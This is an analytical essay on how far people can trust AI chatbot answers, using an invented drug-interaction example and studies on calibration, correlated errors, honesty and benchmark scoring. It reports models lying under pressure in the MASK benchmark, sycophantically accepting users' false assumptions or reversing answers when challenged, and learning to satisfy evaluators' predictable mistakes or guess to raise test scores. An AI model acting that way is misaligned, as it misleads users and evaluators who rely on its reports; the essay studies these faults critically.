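In the drug example, however, the proposal seems to divide the cases too coarsely. If the chatbot relies on its training alone, it has the same route to the facts whether a question uses professional or lay wording and whether or not it contains a false assumption. The proposal would then give all 1,000 interaction questions a single reliability figure of 88%. Reynolds could add that nothing in this arrangement detects a user's false assumption, but that is true of every question, so it gives no reason to separate them. Wording is a property of the question, so testers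 need to divide the cases by wording as well as by route. If the developer adds a check of each assumption against a drug database, the routes change, and testers would have to measure the whole arrangement again.

### Classes for a user, a developer and a regulator

Ernest Sosa once suggested that the relevant types are those about which a community can usefully generalise. Conee and Feldman object that several types may be useful in this way. The objection is fair against a theory of justification, which has to determine whether the user's belief is justified. It is less of a problem for people making decisions, because different decisions can call for different figures. Höltgen's account of when probabilities are useful helps to explain why. We can use calibrated predictions to work out how many events in a set will happen, but not which ones, so they are most useful when we care about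 all the events equally.

A regulator deciding whether a company may offer the chatbot to patients should therefore avoid groups that mix trivial errors with dangerous ones. A wrong date for a film and a missed drug interaction each count as one error in the 92% figure. Even among drug questions, it makes sense to count false reassurance separately from unnecessary warnings. The regulator needs to choose the groups before the test and set a minimum for each, since a company choosing them afterwards could leave out its worst results. Small groups need more questions than they would get in a random sample. To measure an accuracy near 55% to within five points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 380 questions, not 60.

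A developer can use the overall figure to compare two versions of the chatbot on the same questions, especially if the mix of questions matches what customers ask, but it is a poor guide to which errors to fix. Only 27 of the chatbot's 800 errors were on lay questions with false assumptions. Correcting all 27 would raise overall accuracy from 92% to less than 92.3%, while halving the 680 errors on questions that weren't about drug interactions would raise it to 95.4%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have little reason to work on the errors most likely to hurt someone. Multicalibration is useful here because it counts a large error in a small group as a failure, however little that error affects the average.

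The user has a single answer to judge, so they need a figure for a class of questions they can recognise by rereading their own, such as questions with an assumption they haven't checked. Under the figures supposed earlier, the chatbot answers 65% of those correctly. The developer or an independent tester would have to publish that figure.

Users can also change which class their question belongs to. sotto voce's *Reliabilism Applied*, a blog post about trusting AI, asks whether the user is part of the process, since the same model gives better answers to people who prompt it well. If so, a careful user and a careless one are relying on different processes even when they use the same chatbot. In the drug example, the chatbot is right on 260 of the 320 lay questions that contain no assumption, or 81%. Dropping the assumption would raise the chance of a right answer if the assumptions caused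 the errors, but not if people who make assumptions also tend to ask about more difficult drugs. To find out, testers would have to ask about the same drugs with and without the assumption.

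## Whether users can tell when to believe an answer

A published reliability figure for a class of questions is useful only to people who can tell whether their question belongs to that class. People whose question rests on a false assumption usually can't, so they need some other sign that an answer is likely to be right.

### Craig's good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig argues that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Suppose people on the ground want to know whether a tiger is coming, and someone up a tall tree can probably see. Being up the tree is a useful sign because those on the ground can see who is up there without knowing where the tiger is, and because people up the tree are usually right. Someone who always knew whether a tiger was coming would not be a good informant if nobody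 could tell them apart from people who were guessing. Craig adds that an informant must be as likely to be right as the inquirer's concerns require.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, apply this idea to AI systems without assuming the systems have beliefs. They argue that accuracy alone doesn't justify relying on an output. A system must also show the limits of its competence while the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and it must let the user inspect and contest the basis of its answer. An accurate system can fail to show its limits by overstating how certain its correct answers are.

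If a model's accuracy depends on context, users need a way to tell which answers are reliable, and knowing that the model is good in general isn't enough. The drug chatbot has the same name, manner and record whether the user asks a neutral question or a leading one. Users mostly have to go by how the answer reads, how the model did on earlier questions, its stated confidence, and whether a second answer agrees.

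### What people infer from a well-written answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' judgement with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured this confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

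In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues scored how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as the C3 tests, where guessing scores 0.5. The participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The test was harder than everyday use because the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

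A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Such phrases did affect people's confidence, so to see the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the ratings where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, which they gave after reading the model's, were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. In the drug example,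 recognising a doubtful answer would still help, because the user could ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

Newer work also finds that people's confidence is only weakly related to whether the AI is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their confidence averaged about 5.8 when the advice was correct and 5.7 when it was wrong, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

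Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot exchanges from two public collections, using a language model to classify each user's next message. When users replied to a checkable claim from the chatbot, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the claim. The records can't show which users looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a small audit suggested that about a third of the matches were mistakes. The second may be too low, since some links may have been lost when people saved the conversations. Even so, users often read that "research shows" something without getting a link to the research. Appeals to authority were almost unrelated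 to the presence of a link, so they are a poor sign that the user can check the answer.

### From one success to the next question

People who spot-check a source generalise from what they see. They expect someone who can solve university physics problems, for example, to manage simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how people apply such reasoning to models. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

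Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict these changes and compared its predictions with the real performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if a person was willing to use a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst if the person required 99%, although the models differed little at that level. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the others, but its successes also led people to expect too much of it. In one example with another model, people saw Llama 2 work out an economic quantity and expected it to solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong.

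A user might instead trust a model on easy questions and be careful with hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this strategy on older models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They gave the models five kinds of task, each in 15 natural phrasings, and used people's expectations to rate each question's difficulty. Difficulty did predict errors, but the models still made mistakes on very easy questions. In a separate study, people often accepted wrong answers as right, even on questions they could see were difficult. Only easy additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, because people could readily check them.

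Models have improved a great deal since then, but the best ones still failed some families of variants of Google DeepMind's easy questions, which suggests that a question that looks easy won't always get a correct answer. The result about anagrams is probably more durable. An anagram can be hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution by comparing the letters. Users can safely take a model's word more often on questions like this, where a wrong answer is easy to spot, than on questions about drug interactions.

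### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A user can ask a model to rate its confidence in an answer. If answers rated "90%" were right nine times out of ten and those rated "55%" were right about half the time, the rating would be the sign Craig's inquirer needs. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models come close to this.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a request for a probability that the answer was right. They graded the results with the Brier score, which is the average of

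(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% gets 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

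The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good estimates of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored about 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Its lower, better score of 0.103 shows that its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. It is easier to recognise a pure guess of that kind than a mistake about two medicines.

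Results on other tasks vary widely:

- *Filling gaps in proofs:* in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's near-maximum confidence was off by less than one percentage point. Gemini 3.1's was off by 12 points, and some other models were far worse.
- *Question answering by AI agents:* in one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. It claimed 98.5% on average and was right 82.9% of the time.
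- *Unsolved mathematics:* Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures. It put its chances of resolving them at 61.7% on average and succeeded on about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.
- *Guessing an author's age:* six models tried to identify an answer written by a 17-year-old in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

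Stated confidence, like accuracy, is therefore reliable only in some contexts. A mathematician who has learned to trust a model's "99%" about gaps in proofs can't assume that "99%" is as reliable for a drug question, or from the next version of the model. Developers could correct some of these errors by testing stated confidence group by group, as in multicalibration. But if a model gives nearly every answer a confidence above 90%, as GPT-5.6-sol did, its stated confidence can't help the user pick out the wrong ones.

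*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating a model's confidence, including asking the model how confident it was, on 11 models that are now mostly old or small. When different prompts led to the same answer, the estimates usually stayed about the same, as they should. But when a model gave answers with different meanings to the same prompt, the estimates often didn't differ much between them. Such estimates may reflect how hard the question is and give users little indication of whether a particular answer is right.

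Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show that confidence estimates can do well on ordinary tests and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. They gave each question a difficulty and estimated confidence from that alone, so every answer to a question got the same estimate. The estimates were almost perfectly calibrated on average, and they separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.83. A chatbot might similarly tell one user to take two medicines at night and another not to take them together, and claim 90% confidence both times.

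### When two answers agree

Anyone can get a second answer by asking again or asking another model. The value of agreement between the two answers depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose the first and second answers to yes-or-no questions are each right 80% of the time. The table compares the results on 100 questions if their errors are independent and if both are wrong on the same 15 questions.

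| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 64 | 75 |
| Both answers wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Answers disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Share right when they agree | 64 of 68 (94%) | 75 of 90 (83%) |

When two answers agree, the user's chance of having the right answer rises from 80% to 94% if their errors are independent, but only to 83% if the errors are shared. Disagreement is informative in both cases, because each answer is right only half the time when the two differ. But in 100 questions, disagreement exposes 16 of the first answer's 20 errors if the errors are independent, and only five if they are shared.

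Models' errors overlap a lot. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of quantities and measured how strongly their errors correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In three of its four data sets, the correlation was about 0.9 when the same model answered twice and about 0.6 between different models. Errors in yes-or-no answers may behave differently, but if they correlated to the same degree in the invented example, an answer would be right about 81% of the time when one model gave it twice and 84% when two different models agreed on it. Asking a second model would then be better than asking the same one again, but neither would add much to the original 80%.

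Agreement between two models is evidence that a multiple-choice answer is right, because two wrong models can pick different options. The evidence is weaker if they tend to pick the same wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models aren't necessarily better checks on each other.

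Comparing answers from several models doesn't reliably show users which answer to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and concluded that agreement indicates correctness only under some conditions. Models from different companies made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

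### What users can check

A second answer is most useful if it is produced without whatever might have made the first one wrong. Running the same prompt again can expose an error caused by the model's random choice of words, but any false assumption in the prompt will still be there.

| Possible cause of a wrong answer | A check that may expose it |
|---|---|
| Chance variation | Ask the same question again |
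| An assumption in the question | Ask about the assumption directly |
| An earlier remark in the conversation | Ask in a new session |
| A mistake the model learned in training | Read a source, or ask an expert |
| Facts that have changed since training | Read a source that is up to date |

To ask neutrally, a user can check the question for assumptions, which often follow words like "since", "because" and "why". The invented drug question, for example, is about timing but assumes safety. The user should ask about safety first, without hinting at an answer, and mention every medicine and symptom that might matter. Participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues often left out symptoms.

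Asking again in a new session is better than replying "Are you sure?", because a reply leaves the first answer in the model's input and suggests that the user doubts it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models react to such challenges. Gemini 3 Pro was fairly steady, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely likely to change its answer when the user said outright that it was wrong, even though its stated confidence was somewhat higher for right answers. When a model does this, the change shows mainly that the user objected. A new session avoids this problem, but a chatbot with stored memories may still draw on earlier conversations, so users may want to turn memory off.

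Asking a second model is worthwhile if it is quick, mainly because its answer might differ. If the answers conflict, the user should find out why or ask someone who knows, rather than just choose the one that sounds better or expresses more confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the user asked both models the same leading question.

Opening the source is usually the strongest check, but only if the user reads the relevant part. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that citations increased users' trust in one experiment even when they were random. A link to a genuine medicines regulator shows very little about an interaction if the page never mentions the second drug. The user should find the sentence that supports the claim and check that it covers the same medicines, dose and kind of patient. They can also look up the official leaflet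 independently, in case the model has picked a source that fits its mistake. The chatbot may still have helped by giving the user a reason to read the section on interactions.

### Whether checking defeats the purpose

One objection to checking every answer is that people ask chatbots to save time, and if they have to read a leaflet after each answer, they could have just read the leaflet. Clark and colleagues explain the appeal of chatbots using virtues that the philosopher Don Fallis used to assess Wikipedia. These include reliability, speed, and power, which is the ability to answer many questions. Clark and colleagues think few libraries or search engines can compete with language models on speed and power. Users who constantly checked the answers would lose most of the speed.

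Too much caution can also do harm. *The Decision to Verify* notes that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when those predictions are substantially more accurate than human ones. Someone who rejects every unchecked answer might ignore a correct warning to go to hospital.

Users can reply that they don't have to check everything, because they can match their checking to the stakes. A check is worth making if

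*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong answers the check would catch, *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 90% of errors. A cook asks a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric units. If the chatbot gets 5% of such conversions wrong, and a mistake wastes an hour, checking saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes on average. The cook may as well trust the answer.

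In the invented example, by contrast, the chatbot wrongly answers about 35% of lay questions about two medicines that contain an unchecked assumption. The same five-minute check is therefore worth making if a wrong answer would be worse for the user than losing about 16 minutes. A dangerous drug interaction could cause serious injury, which is far worse than that, so the check would be worth making even if the chatbot were wrong only once in a thousand times.

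This reply fits Craig's requirement that an informant be likely enough to be right, given the inquirer's concerns. The chatbot can be a good enough informant for the cook but not for the patient. The reply also makes the user's task easier, because people often know how serious a mistake would be even when they have no idea how likely one is.

But the false assumption can hide the stakes as well as the error. The user who thinks the two medicines are fine together believes the question is only whether to take them in the morning or at night. A wrong answer to that might mean a bad night's sleep, which hardly seems worth five minutes of reading, so the user would skip the check even when applying the rule sensibly.

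Users are therefore safer judging the stakes by the subject than by the particular question. A user can decide in advance to check any answer that affects which medicines they take, what they sign or where they send a large sum of money, however trivial the question seems. This rule will sometimes waste a few minutes, but the user can follow it without first realizing that they have misjudged a question's stakes.

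## What honesty requires of a source whose accuracy varies

Users would have less to check if a chatbot gave unqualified answers only when it had good grounds for them and expressed doubt otherwise. People expect this of an honest adviser. A pharmacist who isn't sure whether two medicines interact should say so, even if a guess would probably be right.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

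Honesty means saying what you believe, while truthfulness means saying what is true, so an honest person who is mistaken can say something untruthful. Owain Evans and colleagues drew this distinction for AI in *Truthful AI* (2021). They preferred standards of truthfulness to standards of honesty because outsiders can check a statement against the facts but can't easily find out what a system believes. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false.

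Many tests that developers present as tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. The researchers first gave the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. They then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They counted the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, and as accurate if the belief matched the facts.

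Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the results show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

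Honesty can also depend on context. A system prompt telling the small model Llama-2-7B to be honest improved its honesty score by 12.2%. A developer who says that a model is honest therefore has to say under which prompts, as they would when saying that it is accurate.

Some of the examples may not involve lying by the model. A model that writes a misleading press statement at a user's request is arguably more like a speechwriter than a liar. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not test whether the model had it. Their score counts both deceiving the user and helping the user deceive others, and only the first matters to someone asking about two medicines.

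### What a model takes to be so if its answers change

When a model's neutral answers disagreed, Ren and colleagues recorded that it had no belief and did not count its statement as a lie. This is sensible, since a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But their honesty score is the share of all examples without a lie, so a model can improve its score by being inconsistent. For example, a model that has consistent beliefs about all of 100 facts and lies about 30 of them scores 70%. A model that has consistent beliefs about only 50 of those facts and lies about 20 scores 80%, although it lies about a larger share of the facts on which it has a belief (40% rather than 30%). Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their analyses by leaving out the cases without a belief.

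The drug example raises a harder problem. Suppose the chatbot always says that the two medicines are dangerous together when the user asks neutrally, but goes along with the user who assumes they are safe. There are at least three explanations:

- The chatbot takes the medicines to be dangerous and is telling the user what the user wants to hear, which is dishonest.
- The user's remark has changed what the chatbot takes to be so, which makes it honest but gullible.
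- The chatbot has no settled view, and the question of honesty doesn't arise.

Ren and colleagues left out prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as claims that new evidence supports something. To include the drug question in such a test, they would have to decide whether "since these two are fine together" is pressure or evidence, though the danger to the user is the same either way.

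*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents a system's beliefs as its model of how things in the world affect one another. It defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to that model, given everything the system has observed. For a chatbot, this includes the user's question. If the chatbot gives a 20% chance that the medicines are safe when asked neutrally, but 60% after the user's remark, then the honest answer is "dangerous" to the neutral question and "safe" to the leading one. By this definition, an honest source can change its answer with the wording, though this one would still have the fault of treating a layperson's assumption as strong evidence.

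Friedl and colleagues describe two ways an honest speaker can say something false. A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but mistaken, and nobody with the same information could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes somebody has bribed them, and so rules out a good goal. This referee is also honest, but had all the information needed to get it right. The gullible chatbot makes the opposite mistake by trusting a report it should have doubted.

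Honest answers and true answers coincide if neither problem arises. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a suitable kind, a system's best guesses will always be correct if the information it receives settles the answer and the system is capable enough. A capable enough system comes close to choosing the best response however its circumstances change.

A chatbot can fail to meet either condition. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, many participants left out important symptoms, so the model often lacked the information to identify the condition. A chatbot that answers a question correctly when it is worded one way and wrongly when it is worded another hasn't adapted well to a change in its circumstances. The theorem therefore doesn't support inferring from a chatbot's honesty that its answers are true.

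Friedl and colleagues also show that developers can't guarantee honesty just by rewarding good answers. A system may learn to give the answers its evaluators would approve of, which match the honest answers until the evaluators face a question they can't judge. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will reproduce them. For example, if the people rating a chatbot's answers seldom notice false assumptions about medicines, the chatbot can get high ratings by answering as if those assumptions were true.

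### What a model may state flatly

Philosophers have proposed rules, called norms of assertion, for when a person may state something without qualification. Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm is that a person should assert something only if they know it. It explains why it sounds wrong to tell someone "your lottery ticket didn't win" based only on the odds, and why "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to almost any claim.

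Jennifer Lackey proposes a weaker norm, that a person should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. Stella, the creationist teacher, breaks the knowledge norm when she teaches evolution, because she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. But she satisfies Lackey's norm, because the evidence makes it reasonable to believe in evolution and is her reason for teaching it.

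If a model has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and the knowledge norm would forbid it to state anything. A more useful version asks whether someone who formed beliefs in the way the model produces answers would have knowledge. Lackey's norm needs less adjustment, since it requires only that the model's information make the claim reasonable. The following invented answers are all true, but the two norms treat them differently:

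| The chatbot's flat statement | Knowledge norm | Lackey's norm |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about a famous interaction, which it gives in every wording | Allowed | Allowed |
| An answer of a kind that is right 95% of the time, though this one could easily have been wrong | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| A dose that it calculates correctly in 13 of 20 runs | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Yes, they're safe together", when it would have agreed with the user anyway | Forbidden | Forbidden |

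Pritchard and the defenders of chatbots disagree about answers like the one with a 95% success rate. The knowledge norm would require a chatbot to qualify many true and useful answers. Lackey's norm would let it give more of them without qualification, but a patient might reasonably want the stricter knowledge norm for advice about medicines.

Lackey's norm forbids the last answer in the table even if plenty of evidence shows that the medicines are safe, because the chatbot gives the answer for a reason other than that evidence. Testers can detect this the same way they detect a lack of sensitivity, by also asking about medicines that are dangerous together.

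Both norms apply only to the claim a speaker makes. A chatbot that can't properly say "the dose is 40 mg" may still be able to say "I get 40 mg, but I often make mistakes in this kind of calculation".

### Why tests reward guessing

Common ways of testing models discourage them from following either norm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

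The errors begin when a model learns to imitate text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, developers should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on such tests, so they tend to choose the ones that guess.

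The remedy is to take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the testers choose. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" if this is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*.

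With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how much the scoring matters. Two models each have a 95% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 40. One model answers every question, and the other says "I don't know" to the 40 hard ones.

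| | Answers everything | Admits ignorance on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score for accuracy alone | 69 | 57 |
| Score if each mistake costs 3 points | −24 | 48 |

Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some school exams do, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models on 4,326 factual questions in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and say "I don't know" if its answers conflicted. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of one point,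 it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores too.

When the models lost three or nine points for each mistake, all four scored below zero without the double check, even though the questions included the scoring rules. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that telling a model to be careful isn't enough.

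### Which confidence the rule needs

A rule to answer only above 75% confidence leaves open which set of cases should determine the confidence. In the invented drug test, the chatbot should answer the user if it uses the 88% figure for interaction questions, but say that it doesn't know if it uses the 55% figure for lay questions with a false assumption.

The penalty at least gives developers a reason to look for such groups. If each mistake loses three points, the chatbot scores 880 − 3 × 120 = 520 on the 1,000 interaction questions. Declining to answer the 60 with false assumptions would lose it 33 right answers but avoid 27 wrong ones, raising its score to 568. Under ordinary scoring, the same change would lower its score by 33 points. But the chatbot would have to recognise such questions.

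Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model follows the rule by comparing how often it is right and wrong at several confidence thresholds. Like other overall tests of calibration, this check can miss poor calibration on a small group of questions.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state one, and that the harm from a mistake depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If a wrong answer about medicines does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be 90%. The chatbot would then fall below the threshold on interaction questions as a whole, not just on those with false assumptions.

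### Company rules

Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Being truthful means that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is roughly what this discussion calls honesty. Being calibrated means that it conveys no more or less confidence than it has. These rules cover only sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't count as lying.

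The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's reason for emphasizing honesty, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs say about themselves and the world. Honesty alone can't make what an AI says about the world trustworthy. If a gullible Claude sincerely accepted a user's false assumption about two medicines, it would follow the rule to assert only what it believes and still mislead the user. Calibration protects the user better, provided Claude is less confident on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong.

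OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) treats mistakes as a source of harm, which a model can reduce by trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no numbers. That ranking is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1, so a model that guesses at 10% confidence and one that stays silent at 90% would both be consistent with it.

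In OpenAI's tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and honesty was among the areas that improved. But the overall figure also covers areas such as avoiding prohibited content, so it is weak evidence of how often a model admits doubt about a drug interaction.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which measures they used. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. This second requirement would be the most useful for the drug chatbot, since a provider that knew about the 55% figure could hardly comply by publishing only the 92%. The duty covers systems in listed areas or in certain regulated products, which can include medical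 devices, so many general chatbots fall outside it. It was originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

Courts face a similar question when someone offers a machine's output as evidence. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment until February 2026. It would take effect only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress doesn't block it. When machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert, the rule would require it to meet the standard for expert testimony if the same evidence from an expert would have to. That standard requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A good average score wouldn't be enough, because the court would have to consider whether the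 system was reliable on the question at hand. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

Neither of these rules requires a chatbot to tell the truth in ordinary conversation. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found only limited duties of this kind in European law, mostly for particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They worry more about "careless speech" than about obvious inventions. Careless speech consists of plausible, confident answers with small errors, oversimplifications or biases that gradually degrade what people know. They propose that providers have a legal duty to reduce it. They cite as one precedent a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, even though no employee had written them.

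Wachter and colleagues' proposal makes the provider responsible, which avoids the problem that a model can't be held responsible for what it says. It would be hard to enforce as a general duty because a court would have to decide how many small errors are too many and on which questions. Wachter and colleagues themselves criticise developers for reducing truth to agreement with a fixed set of reference answers, and want more open and democratic ways of deciding what models should treat as true. A duty to publish error rates for specified kinds of question would achieve less, but a regulator could check whether a company had complied.

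### What the developer and the user owe

If a model can't take on responsibility, any obligations it seems to have to its users belong to its developer, who decides how to train it, whether to penalise guesses and whether to add a check of users' assumptions.

A developer that publishes a score is making its own assertion, so the norms of assertion apply to it directly. In the invented example, "The chatbot answered 92% of our test questions correctly" is true. But on a page that advertises the chatbot to patients, it implies that they can expect 92% too. With the mix of patients' questions assumed earlier, the real figure would be about 74%. A developer that knows this should publish the lower figure, and one that has never tested patients' questions has no reasonable basis for implying any figure for them.

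Someone who passes on a model's answer takes on a responsibility that the model couldn't. Suppose the user tells a sister who takes the same two medicines, "They're fine together." The sister will assume that the user has read a leaflet or asked a pharmacist, and if the claim is false she can complain to the user. She also can't tell that the user had already assumed this when asking the chatbot. The user would give her a better idea of how far to rely on the claim by saying, "The chatbot said so when I asked what time to take them."

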